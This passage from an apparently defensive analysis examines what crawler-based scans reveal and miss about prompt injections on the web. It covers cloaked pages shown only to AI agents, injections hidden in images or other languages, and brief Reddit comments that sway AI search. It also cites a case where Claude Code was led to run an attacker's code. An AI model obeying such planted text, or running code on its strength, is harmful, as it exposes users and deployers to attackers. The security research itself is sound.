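Both large scans cover only public pages that a crawler can copy, so they miss email (the route for EchoLeak), company knowledge bases, agents' memories and sites that require a login. Common Crawl also skips sites whose owners ask crawlers to stay away. Owners who dislike bots enough to plant injections may be especially likely to make that request, so the scans may also undercount defensive injections.

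A malicious site can also show AI agents a different page from the one it shows ordinary visitors and crawlers. Khodayari and colleagues point out that Common Crawl would store only the harmless version. Their search also misses injections that are inside images, in most languages other than English, or not worded closely to a phrase on their list.

The list of search terms also affects some of their conclusions. They report that 99% of the injections try to replace the model's task directly, and they recommend that defenders look for this pattern first. But that figure describes only the injections this method can find, and many of the search terms were versions of a command to replace the task. The search would seldom have matched an injection worded as a helpful notice, like those in *Mind the Web*.

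Both scans miss almost all false evidence, because it contains no instruction. Neither would have flagged Germain's article about hot-dog-eating journalists or a promotional comment on Reddit. Such a comment can sway an agent with as few as 13 words, according to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. To find such text, a scanner would have to distinguish dishonest recommendations from honest ones.

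### How reassuring the crude attacks are

Judging by the scans, explicit injections pose a low risk to an agent that reads ordinary pages. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 random pages a day. If one page in 124,000 contains an injection, the agent would meet one about every 12 days. If it followed 3.9% of them, it would obey one about every 10 months, and would most likely output some random numbers. But real agents read pages that a search engine has chosen, and the two campaigns Zscaler reported show that attackers can influence that choice.

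The scans are weaker evidence about sophisticated attacks, because a phrase search finds injections that reuse well-known phrases. If a search finds 90% of crude injections but only 5% of subtle ones, and it turns up 100 crude injections and one subtle one, the web probably contains about 111 crude and 20 subtle ones. Subtle attacks would then make up 15% of the total but only 1% of what the researchers see. These detection rates are hypothetical, since nobody knows the true ones.

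Crude attempts also don't show that agents can resist better ones. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) describes a researcher who got Claude Code to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time when it was asked to summarize a web page. Anthropic said the product was working as designed. The page was made for that agent, whereas most injections on the web are fixed texts that don't seem to have been adapted to any particular system.

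Google attributes the lack of sophistication to the fact that, until recently, these attacks were difficult and an agent that obeyed often couldn't carry out the harmful action reliably. Both conditions are changing as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work. The damage also depends on what the agent is allowed to do. "A browser AI that can only summarize is low-risk," a researcher at the security company Forcepoint said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. A company deploying an agent that can make payments or run programs shouldn't treat the scarcity of sophisticated attacks in 2025 and early 2026 as protection.
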